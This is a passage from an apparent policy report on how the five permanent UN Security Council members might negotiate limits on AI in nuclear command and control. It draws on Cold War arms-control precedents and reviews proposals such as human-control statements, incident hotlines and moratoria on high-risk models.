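| France | Did not oppose | Wanted a mandate to negotiate | Endorsed all three |
| Russia | Voted against | Refused to negotiate | Endorsed none |
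| United Kingdom | Did not oppose | Did not join the call for a mandate | Endorsed all three |
| United States | Voted against | Preferred voluntary norms | Endorsed the first two |

The P5 process has an advantage over the other three forums on nuclear command because American and Russian officials both attend and the subject is within its remit. The UN exchange took place without the United States, and Russia does not take part in REAIM. Other forums are better suited to conventional weapons, since the P5 process excludes almost every country that uses armed drones or faces attack by them.

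### Four possible scopes

The five could define the subject narrowly or broadly. Each scope in this table includes the ones above it.

| Scope | What it adds | Likeliest to resist |
|---|---|---|
| The launch decision only | Software that could order a nuclear strike | Russia |
| All of NC3 | Warning, advice to leaders and the transmission of orders | China and Russia |
| Conventional systems that affect nuclear forces | Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, cyber operations, drones near missile bases or radars | The United States |
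| All military AI | Everything else, from battlefield targeting to logistics | The United States and Russia |

Limiting the AI talks to the nuclear launch decision would be the easiest scope to agree on, because only Russia would have to make a new commitment. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group suggest that the five leaders issue a short declaration to follow up their January 2022 statement on avoiding nuclear war. Russia might refuse because of its Perimeter system or because it objects to the lack of definitions.

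But such a declaration would change little, because no government is known to be planning to let software order a strike. It would not affect the warnings and advice a leader relies on, and the five might treat the problem as solved. The one serious question left for officials to discuss would be whether a leader who switches on automatic retaliation in advance has made a human decision.

If the agenda covered all of NC3, the five could discuss how a false warning might reach a leader, or how software might narrow the options that advisers present. Britain, France and the United States could hardly object in principle, because their joint pledge of 2022 already covers these steps. The 2025 policy brief also takes this approach. It proposes keeping people in control of assessing the output of decision-support software, and physically separating the launch command from warning and decision-support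 systems so that an error could not pass automatically between them.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem here than with the launch decision. China has accepted human control only over that decision, and it is still building its early-warning system, so it may not want to accept limits on that system or answer questions about it yet. Russia would probably say that the five cannot discuss nuclear command separately from strategic stability as a whole. The United States might agree to discuss the subject but resist particular questions, since the Pentagon wants AI to give it a "decision advantage". The five would also have to exclude trivial uses, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, or they could waste much of their time on them.

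Adding conventional systems that affect nuclear forces would bring in some of the uses most likely to start an arms race. The policy brief argues that better tracking mainly threatens China, which depends on mobile launchers, and that the other four are less exposed because they rely more on submarines. That understates Russia's concern, because Russia also keeps much of its land-based force on mobile launchers. China and Russia would both have a reason to attend if they could question American officials about tracking. Many experts at the June 2024 meeting also thought the five could not discuss AI in nuclear command separately from cyber and space security.

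The United States would resist most, because it does not intend to give up the conventional advantages under discussion. Britain and France would share some of that reluctance because they hunt Russian submarines. Russia would welcome the subject and try to add missile defence, but might be less willing to discuss its own missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

The limits of this scope would also be hard to define. Almost any long-range drone can reach a radar station. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but Indian officers denied at the time that they had hit a suspected nuclear site. The five would face similar disputes about what counts as a nuclear target.

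*All military AI.* The broadest scope would avoid these disputes over boundaries. It would also match the American account of the understanding between Trump and Xi, which covers military decisions in general. And it would cover AI used in conventional war, which can turn nuclear even if nobody uses AI in nuclear command.

An agenda covering all military AI would be too much for one or two meetings a year, and officials who work on nuclear doctrine have no particular expertise in infantry drones or supply software. Washington has rejected broad international governance of AI, and Russia opposes binding rules in every forum where the subject comes up. France pressed for a negotiating mandate in Geneva and would not want to give Moscow an excuse to move the discussion to a smaller group. An agenda this broad would also be the most open to the objection that five states should not make rules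 for all.

Nuclear command as a whole is probably the best place for the P5 process to start, with discussion limited to warning, advice to leaders and the transmission of orders. Perry World House's reply about the pace of change is most convincing for nuclear command, and the five have the clearest right to make the rules for it. Delegations could still name the conventional systems that worry them when they describe the risks they perceive, as they already do for other threats. Russia would then have less reason to complain that the others had isolated the subject from strategic stability, and the United States would not have to accept its conventional forces as a separate agenda item.

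## What earlier arms control forums show about running such talks

If the five agree to discuss AI in nuclear command, they will have to decide who meets, how often, what stays private and what happens when members fall out over something else. They can draw on their own experience, having held talks about arms sales in 1991 and 1992 and helped negotiate the nuclear test ban. The United States and Russia have also run hotlines, a private commission and stability talks at various times since the 1960s.

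That record can make arms control look more effective than it was. Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that some American–Soviet treaties mostly confirmed what both sides already planned to do. They add that relations improved before the deep cuts of the late 1980s, not because of them. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), calls the American experience with arms control "checkered". Some forums may look successful only because they met when relations were already good. The precedents are therefore better evidence about how to run talks than about how far talks reduce the risk of war.

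| Forum | Members | Who did the work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-sales talks, 1991–92 | The five | Senior officials and experts | Ended after three rounds, when China withdrew |
| Test-ban experts' group, 1976–96 | Open to many states | Mostly seismologists | Prepared the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty |
| Standing Consultative Commission, 1972–2002 | United States and Soviet Union, later four successor states | Commissioners with small staffs | Closed when the United States left the treaty it served |
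| Hotline, accidents agreement and risk reduction centres, from 1963 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Leaders and duty staff | Still in use |
| Strategic Stability Dialogue, 2021–22 | United States and Russia | Deputy ministers and working groups | Stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine |

### Talks that stopped over other disputes

The closest forerunner of the P5 process was a series of meetings on arms sales to the Middle East. Iraq had fought the Gulf War largely with weapons from the Soviet Union, France and China. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush asked the main suppliers to restrain destabilising sales to the region. As UNIDIR's *President George H.W. Bush Unveils His Middle East Arms Control Initiative* recounts, he also wanted countries there to stop producing or acquiring material for nuclear weapons. The five permanent members accounted for 85 per cent of the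 world's arms exports, according to JTA's *Leading Arms Producing Nations Agree on Need for Disarmament in Middle East*, so they could have achieved a good deal on their own.

The five permanent members moved quickly, and in Paris in July 1991 their representatives gave Bush's plan a "virtual point-by-point endorsement", in the words of The Christian Science Monitor's *Big Five to Cut Arms Sales*. Experts then worked on guidelines for conventional weapons, which the five adopted in London on 17 and 18 October. The five also promised to inform one another about arms transfers to the Middle East, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. Richard Clarke, an American assistant secretary of state, called the result "a major breakthrough", according to a New York Times report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education. The guidelines told governments to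 avoid sales likely to prolong a conflict or raise tension, but each government judged its own sales. When the third round took place in Washington in May 1992, the five were still working out how to consult one another in confidence, which Hansard (1992) lists as an item for that meeting.

In September 1992 Bush, while campaigning for re-election, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. The Independent reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador and warned that China "would find it difficult to stay" in the five-power talks. Two weeks after Bush's decision, a State Department official said that China would not attend the next meeting, for which the five had not yet set a date. The Los Angeles Times article *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms* reported that China was taking part that same day in separate multilateral talks on Middle Eastern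 arms control. Beijing thus kept discussing the subject but left the forum whose purpose the American sale had most obviously contradicted, and it lost little by leaving. Late that year Lumpe (1992), of the Federation of American Scientists, urged the incoming Clinton administration to rescue the "sputtering" talks, but UNIDIR counts only three rounds in all.

Diplomats often call this kind of episode linkage, meaning that a government makes talks on one subject depend on another. The two subjects were close in this case, since the fighter sale was itself an arms transfer. It also appeared to break a 1982 American commitment to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. The equivalent in talks on AI would be a member discussing the dangers of tracking software at one meeting, then unveiling a new system for finding mobile missiles before the next.

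China has since been more selective about which talks it leaves. In 2024 it broke off nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan but kept attending P5 meetings. Beijing may value the five-power format more than it did in 1992, or it may see little point in walking out of meetings that require so little of it.

The American–Russian Strategic Stability Dialogue of 2021 stopped over a far graver dispute. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had extended New START by five years in February, two days before it was due to expire. In June, at a summit in Geneva, they launched the dialogue to prepare for what would follow the treaty. Reif and Bugos reported for the Arms Control Association that Biden expected to know within six months to a year whether it was "a strategic dialogue that matters". Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the delegations,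 which included officials from several ministries.

At their second meeting, on 30 September, the two sides created two working groups. *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups* (Bugos, 2021) reports that one would address the principles and objectives of future arms control. The other was called the Working Group on Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects, a name useful to anyone drafting an agenda on AI because it does not limit discussion to particular technologies, or even to weapons. Russia could use it to raise missile defence and long-range conventional missiles, and the United States could raise new Russian delivery systems. The Congressional Research Service (2021) thought the wider dialogue could include emerging technologies and operational practices, and Russia Matters described it as already covering risks from space and cyber technologies. An official could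 have brought up AI in early warning without first agreeing on a definition of AI. But the groups met too briefly to show whether such a broad mandate would have led to agreement.

Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that the groups showed modest promise in December 2021 and January 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States decided not to resume them, although Russia said it was ready to continue. The United States reversed that decision in 2023, but Russia then refused.

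Sokov doubts that governments can isolate arms control from the rest of their relations unless they decide to. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded their first strategic arms agreements in 1972, during the Vietnam War, because President Richard Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow and limited the war's political effect on the talks. The talks had no feature of their own that protected them from the war. In 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the next treaty.

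An organiser can't prevent states from tying arms talks to other disputes, but can influence how much work continues when ministers stop meeting. The 2021 working groups existed to prepare the next full session, so when the political talks ended, their work ended too. A technical group with its own mandate and calendar might have continued.

### Experts who started before the negotiators

Such a group helped prepare the nuclear test ban. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and the main obstacle was verification. From far away, a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake, and the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases. Sokov notes that delegations kept meeting even when they had no prospect of success. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, their governments wanted an agreement and reached one within months. The 1963 treaty banned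 tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

To make partial progress on the rest, Sweden proposed a group to study the technical side of verification while governments still disagreed about whether a ban could be verified at all, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, according to *The GSE Story*, a history by Console, a former member. The group, mostly seismologists, had to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system.

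The group of seismologists worked for 20 years and kept meeting after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke off their own test-ban negotiations in 1980. It ran worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995 to test whether stations in many countries could exchange and interpret data. Formal negotiations on a complete ban opened in January 1994 under a mandate to take account of the group's work, according to the Acronym Institute. The negotiators could then debate a network that experts had already tested.

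Progress was still slower than some had hoped. The chair, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before the NPT conference of April 1995, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), but the negotiations went on until August 1996. The Cold War had ended, and Russia, the United States and France had all suspended testing before the talks began, so technical preparation did not create the political opening.

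The narrow mandate protected the experts but also limited their work. *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* explains that governments confined them to seismic methods for political reasons. Negotiators later had to add stations that detect the sound of explosions in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles. The group had no say over the most sensitive question, which was how small an explosion had to be before it no longer counted as a test.

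The five nuclear-weapon states initially disagreed about which nuclear explosions to permit. All wanted to keep checking their weapons, and several wanted to continue very small nuclear explosions. The United States was considering a limit equivalent to a few pounds of TNT, while Russia favoured about ten tons and France more than a hundred. China wanted an exception for "peaceful" explosions, such as those to dig canals. Each limit suited the country that proposed it, and other states could not reliably tell a permitted explosion from one slightly over the limit.

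The deadlock broke in August 1995. France had announced in June that it would resume testing in the Pacific, prompting worldwide protests, and on 10 August it declared that the treaty should ban explosions of any size. Bill Clinton took the same position the next day. JASON, a panel of independent scientists, had just advised the American government that very small tests would add little to its confidence in existing warheads. Clinton also promised the weapons laboratories money for computers and for experiments without nuclear explosions. Britain adopted the position in September and Russia by the next spring, and in June 1996 China dropped its demand for an exception.

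The five accepted zero partly because it was simpler than any other limit, and partly because at least one of them could show its own weapons experts that the loss was bearable. For AI in nuclear command, this suggests choosing a simple prohibition over a scale of permitted automation. "No launch without a human decision" is easier to agree on than a rule about how much of a warning system software may run. A government would also need its own commanders and engineers to say they could do without whatever it gave up.

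Even when a standard is simple and the five agree on what it means, they can still accuse one another of breaking it. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one, so the meaning of its zero-yield standard depends on what the five told one another and said in public. That understanding has survived for thirty years. In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the American official who accused China of a secret test, acknowledged that all five had agreed to ban any test explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association. He complained that the monitoring system cannot verify compliance with so strict a standard. The recent proposal on test monitoring therefore deals with detection and does not change the rule.

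The treaty's later history also shows the risk of five powers trying to write rules for others. The negotiations ended without consensus in August 1996 because India objected, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the treaty has still not entered into force. It cannot until 44 named states ratify it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea as well as China and the United States.

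### A commission that met in private

At their first talks on strategic arms, in late 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union decided that any agreement would need a permanent body to deal with disputes. They created it in December 1972 in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972). The Commission covered an interim agreement on offensive missiles, an earlier agreement on nuclear accidents, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

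Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy to the Standing Consultative Commission, and supplied as many advisers as it liked. The Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. Under its regulations, the commissioners could send each other messages between sessions and set up working groups. The commissioners had to meet in private, and could publish their proceedings only if both agreed.

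The mandate covered compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second part let a commissioner ask about something odd without accusing anyone of cheating. Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told senators that both parts had led to useful exchanges, in a secret hearing later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

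The hearing and the State Department report printed with it show how this worked in practice:

- In 1973 American intelligence found new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet side explained that they were launch-control posts. The Americans kept watching, concluded that this was true and closed the matter in early 1977.
- The Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The Soviet side denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it.
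- By early 1976 the Soviet Union had failed to dismantle 41 old launchers on time. It admitted this before the Americans could complain, and agreed to finish by 1 June and keep new missile submarines from starting sea trials until then. It met both conditions.
- The Soviet side objected to shelters of about 2,700 square feet that the Americans put over missile silos during building work. The United States said they were only protection against the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

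In two of these cases a government changed its conduct while denying that it had done anything wrong, and in none of them did a government have to confess publicly. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought privacy had contributed substantially to the results. The Soviet side thought so too, and complained when American newspapers speculated about violations before a special session in early 1975.

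The commission's talks were private, but the American government informed six congressional committees of any specific understandings. Graybeal stressed that the privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the government in Washington could publish. The P5 process is also secret but, unlike the commission, it has no agreed procedure that lets one member raise a doubt, requires the others to answer or records the outcome.

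The Commission was much less useful where the two sides had not agreed on what a term meant. The interim agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators could not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own on the last day of the talks. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missiles it replaced, and the Americans had to accept that this was not a violation. Graybeal concluded that one side's interpretation does not bind anyone else. Likewise, an American official may believe that "human control" covers warning software, but this would not commit China to more than Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima.

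Graybeal also warned against too much precision, because the other side can design around an exact limit. The ABM Treaty did not define testing a radar "in an ABM mode", which left the Americans free to challenge the Soviet radar. A text on AI might need to state exactly which decisions people must make, but use looser wording about ways of evading that requirement.

The Commission's influence declined in the 1980s. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration played down its role, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The most serious dispute concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, but this one was deep inside Soviet territory. The Americans raised it in the Commission in 1983. Soviet officials claimed that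 the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually conceded in the Commission that it would do this poorly. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it.

Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on strategic arms, and American officials had warned that the Senate might reject one while the radar stood. Podvig and Woolf do not credit the Commission with settling the matter, but it had helped both sides reach a common understanding of the facts even while they disagreed about the law.

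The commission set up under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), a similar body, could be very flexible when both governments wanted a solution. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads, which the treaty did not allow. The United States chose not to contest this, and the commission agreed that inspectors would recognise the "new" missile by a red-painted box on the front of its container.

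The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had a commission, but the two governments did not use it in time. The United States raised its suspicions about a Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the commission did not meet on the subject until late 2016. American officials did not name the missile until late 2017, and they never showed Russia or the public their evidence. The treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf think Washington made the case harder to resolve by presenting it slowly and opaquely, though they doubt either government was still committed enough to save the treaty.

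The Standing Consultative Commission outlived the Soviet Union. According to *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996), it finished its 52nd session in June 1996 with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States taking part. Ifft (2019), who was the acting American commissioner at its final session, describes that session in *The Demise of the ABM Treaty*. Around midnight on 12 December 2001, Ifft learned by telephone that the United States would announce its withdrawal from the treaty the next morning. Ifft told the other delegations at a meeting in the Russian mission. Ifft suspects that the session never had a chance of saving the treaty, but thinks the personal trust built there may have helped keep the aftermath calm.

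### Lines that stay open

The arrangements that have lasted longest mainly carry messages. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters, not telephones, so that leaders could read and translate a message before replying. Both governments used it during the 1967 Middle East war and have since replaced the equipment several times.

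In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. It commits each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use "as it deems necessary". Each must notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each must also do so if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could create a risk of nuclear war. The Standing Consultative Commission later negotiated a protocol to speed up these messages. The Soviet Union made similar agreements with France in 1976 and Britain in 1977.

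This agreement has stayed relevant longer than most arms control texts because it describes events rather than technologies. If an AI program in an American warning centre reported missiles that were not there, or if an intruder corrupted the program, the duty to notify Russia could apply without any change in the wording. The agreement's weakness is that each government decides whether an event was serious enough to report. No public record suggests that Moscow told Washington about its false alarm of September 1983, and outsiders learned of it only in the 1990s. Newspapers had already reported the American false alarm of November 1979 when Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain about it. Governments are reluctant to reveal that their warning systems have failed, and they would probably be just as reluctant if an AI model caused the failure.

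The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres began as a more ambitious idea. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, help manage crises and host discussions of doctrine. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to explore the idea in 1985, and their governments signed an agreement in September 1987, which the Los Angeles Times reported under the headline "Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord". The two centres would exchange the notifications that other agreements required, and little more. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the American delegation suggested wider uses, such as notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

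The centres started with a limited role that grew over time. In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart under two agreements. By 2023 it served 13 agreements, covering conventional and chemical weapons and cyber incidents as well as nuclear arms, and communicated with more than 50 international partners. Staff tested the line to Moscow every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think starting with a limited role allowed the centres to expand, since governments could add new kinds of message to a system that already worked.

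The line has also carried messages that no treaty required. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's usual military link to Moscow was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Russia about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry of the launch, but a notice sent through the centre in the defence ministry might well have reached the radar crews.

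The centres kept working after the stability dialogue stopped in 2022. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, but both sides kept notifying each other of missile launches under an older agreement. Duty staff could do this without a minister deciding each day whether to talk to the other side. This arrangement is probably the best protection against linkage in any of these precedents, although it protects only routine messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the centres were never meant to deal with deliberate nuclear threats, and that there is little public evidence that they have prevented accidental escalation.

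Governments do not necessarily use the system for every subject added to it. The United States and Russia have been able to exchange notices about cyber incidents since 2013, and the American centre also handles such notices among European states. Figures from the centre's director show only 26 cyber messages across both arrangements between 2017 and 2022, compared with 12,892 under New START. The treaty required a message whenever certain weapons moved or changed status. No such rule covers cyber incidents, and a government that reports one may reveal a weakness or how it detected the intruder. A channel for AI failures would have the same problem unless the five agreed on events that always required a message.

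Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose that Britain, France and China set up their own centres and join a network of all five states. The five would begin with briefings on how existing notifications work, then agree to exchange notices of missile launches, and later build a shared technical system. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need persuading, because its officials are not used to routine communications without constant oversight from above.

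The centres and the 2021 dialogue suggest that talks at different levels need different mandates. Duty staff and technical experts did well with a narrow mandate, because their task was clear and the work rarely became a political problem. Senior officials needed a broad one, because Russia would not discuss nuclear weapons without also discussing the other capabilities that worried it. The five could give their senior officials a general item on capabilities with strategic effects, and ask a separate expert group to look only at how people and software handle missile warnings.

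### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cold War negotiators chose what to limit partly according to what satellites could see. Each country was threatened by the other's missiles and warheads, but Graybeal told the senators that from about 1966 the Americans concentrated on launchers, because intelligence could monitor them more easily. A silo takes months to build and stays in one place, so analysts can count the silos and know roughly how many missiles could be in them.

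AI has no equally good substitute to count. The number of programs in a command centre is almost useless for judging the danger they pose, since one faulty program that merges all the warning data may matter more than fifty that schedule repairs. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the computers inside are forecasting the weather or choosing targets. Engineers can copy a program in minutes and change how it behaves with an update that leaves no visible trace.

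According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States used to judge treaties by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was still under construction, years before it could have been of any use. Military AI undermines this standard because a government that secretly let software discard warnings, or connected a warning system to launch orders, might give no sign before a crisis.

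Disputes would be harder to settle for the same reason. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the two sides were usually discussing a silo, a radar or a shelter that each knew the other could see. The Americans answered one Soviet question with photographs of a radar site before and after it was dismantled. A government that suspected a rival's warning software would probably have learned about it from a spy or by breaking into a network, and could lose that source by presenting the evidence. It would be tempted to accuse the rival but withhold the proof, as the United States did with the Russian cruise missile. If the accused government offered test results or computer logs in its defence, the accuser would have to wonder whether they were genuine.

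The test-ban experts are a more encouraging precedent, because they started work when governments doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Experts on AI might also find methods that do not exist today. But an underground explosion unavoidably shakes the ground, and stations thousands of miles away can record the shock, while a program running on an isolated military computer need not send any signal to the outside world.

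The comparison with earlier arms control is strongest for arrangements that did not depend on counting or monitoring weapons. Leaders can use a hotline without knowing what is inside each other's computers, and a government can report a false alarm without handing over the software that caused it. The five can also compare what they mean by "human control" without seeing any code, just as they compared nuclear terms for their glossary.

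Some of what matters about AI in nuclear command is also physical. Warning centres have duty officers, screens and drills, which are harder to change overnight than a program. The 1987 visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar site is a reasonable guide to what outsiders might learn from seeing such a place. Three members of the US Congress made useful observations about where the radar stood and which way it faced, but their visit did not end the dispute. Visitors to a warning centre could watch an officer check an alarm during a drill, but they could not be sure that the software would wait for the officer in a real attack.

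## Agreeing first measures and checking that they are kept

If the five take up AI in nuclear command, they can choose from measures analysts have proposed, which range from a one-sentence statement to a halt on using whole classes of AI model. The easiest measures require governments to reveal almost nothing, so other governments would have very little to check. Checking the stricter measures would require information about warning and command systems that every nuclear power keeps secret.

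### Four packages of proposals

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) proposed an early, detailed package of measures for the five permanent members. The European Leadership Network, with support from the US State Department, had commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on the subject. It then brought experts from all five countries together for crisis exercises. Many participants preferred traditional warning systems to AI, and they were more willing to trust an AI recommendation that matched what they already believed.

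Saltini's main proposal is to rate each use of AI before deciding whether to allow it. The rating depends on whether people can understand how a model reaches its output, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability covers errors presented as fact, weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and how well people can steer the model's behaviour. The rating also depends on where in nuclear command a government would use the model and how much the model would do without supervision.

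| Impact if the AI fails | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Saltini presents this as the basis for a scoring system but does not assign weights, and the choice of weights would matter a great deal. Suppose officials scored technological risk from 1 to 5, impact from 1 to 4 and autonomy from 1 to 3, then added the scores. A language model suggesting options to a president might score 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, while a simple rule-based machine that retaliated automatically might score only 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 and so rank as less dangerous. Multiplying the scores gives the same order. The five would therefore need a separate rule against autonomous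 retaliation, whatever its score. They might also want to move sensor analysis out of the moderate band, because a program that merges all the warning data can make one false alarm look like two.

Saltini would use the ratings to set the terms of a moratorium on the riskiest models. Other recommendations include national reports on how each government manages AI risk, a "fear mapping" exercise in which governments say what worries them about nuclear AI, and a joint laboratory where they would attack one another's AI applications to find weaknesses.

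Besides the leaders' declaration and new glossary terms, the framework that the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group published in February 2025 proposes that each government audit the AI in its nuclear command, rehearse crises that involve it and fund research on backups, such as two programs trained on different data to do the same job. If probabilistic AI helped to detect threats, officers would have another source to compare it with. The five would jointly write testing standards and set up a way to contact one another when a system malfunctioned. Technical experts would meet periodically and senior military leaders every two years. The five would also create an intergovernmental agency, which could begin with joint training if governments resisted giving it a larger role.

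The framework would also ban cyberattacks on nuclear command, the deliberate spread of corrupted training data, and AI that might start a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. In its general form, the ban covers AI used "with the intent to cause harm", but intent is a weak basis for a rule. An earlier US–Chinese pledge not to steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks also depended on intent. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, neither government trusted the other to judge it. Banning entry into a rival's nuclear network for any purpose would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would resist it.

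In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (SIPRI, 2025), Su, Wan and colleagues look for goals that governments could reach soon. One is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons, so that no state could evade it by calling a system conventional. Governments could also set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, publish national declarations, and add AI failures to the "fail-safe" reviews in which they look for ways their nuclear safeguards could break down.

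Governments are unlikely to give up a capability that might bring them an advantage, so Su and colleagues also propose rules on how armed forces use it. Their model is the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close to one another. A modern equivalent might cover underwater drones near missile submarines. Such rules could soon be needed, because Australia, Britain and the United States planned in December 2023 to test AI on sonar data as a way of tracking Chinese submarines.

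The newest package comes from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They published separate American and Chinese proposals in September 2026 under the title Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the main points:

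- Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

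The 2025 framework would forbid cyberattacks on nuclear command, but Sisson's rule would still let a person order one. That makes Sisson's rule easier for both governments to accept, but an attack ordered by a human would be no less dangerous to its victim. The rule's main benefit would be preventing attacks that neither government wanted. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Seven measures, from easiest to hardest

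The table orders the measures by a judgement of how hard each would be to agree. Governments could take them in a different order. The United States and China, for example, have already started work on a channel for AI incidents without agreeing what human control means.

| Measure | What a state must reveal | How cheating might show |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on human control | Almost nothing beyond its declared policy | A leak, or an exercise that includes automatic launch |
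| Shared definitions | Which meanings it cannot accept | Official papers that use a term differently |
| Briefings on national policy | Which tasks it lets software do | Contracts, budgets or drills that contradict the briefing |
| Incident notification and a crisis channel | That something went wrong, and roughly when | Another state detects an incident that nobody reported |
| Exchange of testing practices | Methods and pass marks, but not code | Failures that the described tests should have caught |
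| Ban on named uses | Whether it has or plans such a system | Trials of a vehicle; very little for software |
| Moratorium on high-risk models | Which models it uses, and where | Purchasing records, informers or espionage |

A joint statement is easy because four of the five have already made similar promises. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a sceptical article in AI Frontiers, instead attributes the ease to Biden and Xi ruling out something that neither would ever have considered. If that is right, a statement by all five would change little unless Russia had to alter a system to comply. The closest thing to a Russian position is a remark by Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the country's land-based missile forces. Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 he called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which leaves room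 for a change of mind.

A statement could also fail if it satisfied only the five. Officials from states without nuclear weapons have complained in private meetings that the principle of human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, this is why the United States left the principle out of the final version of its 2023 declaration on military AI. The five could reduce the problem by adding that nothing in their text makes nuclear use acceptable.

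Definitions are difficult, starting with that of NC3. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, while the American term covers a much larger set of infrastructure. Shanahan adds that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it and includes people and procedures as well as equipment. A promise to keep people in charge "throughout NC3" could therefore cover different things in Beijing and Washington.

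Jiang's preferred phrase also has a problem, because Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement, and the United States generally prefers to speak of human judgement over the use of force. The five might do better to list what a person must be able to do. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, states have mentioned having enough information, exercising judgement, and interrupting or deactivating a system. The effort would fail if officials spent years on wording or settled on terms so loose that no existing system could violate them.

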